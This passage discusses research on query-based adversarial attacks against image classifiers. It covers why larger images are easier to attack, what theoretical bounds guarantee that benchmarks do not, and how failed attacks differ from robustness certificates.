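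Most of the query bounds grow with image size, but Zheng and colleagues found that attacks succeed more often on larger images. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change. In the four-pixel model, a limit of 0.05 per pixel lets the attacker lower the sum by 0.2, and in a similar model with eight pixels, the attacker could lower it by 0.4. The bounds are on the number of queries needed to find a good direction in the worst case, but when there are many values to change, even a poor direction may flip the label.

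The theorems also cover cases that the benchmarks leave out. Binary search works even on decision boundaries that the trained networks in these tests probably don't have. When the input is very small and a bound on the gradient is known, a grid search that finds no adversarial example rules out any in which the wrong class leads by a clear margin.

A failed attack in the benchmarks doesn't support that kind of conclusion. Zheng and colleagues found images on which every attack failed or needed a very large number of queries. They infer from pictures of the regions around these images that the images lie far from any border. They also describe cases in which a score-based attack fails but a white-box attack succeeds, which shows that an adversarial example existed. A robustness certificate could rule out an adversarial example for an image on which every attack fails, but neither they nor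 Duwe and colleagues included a network built to provide such certificates.
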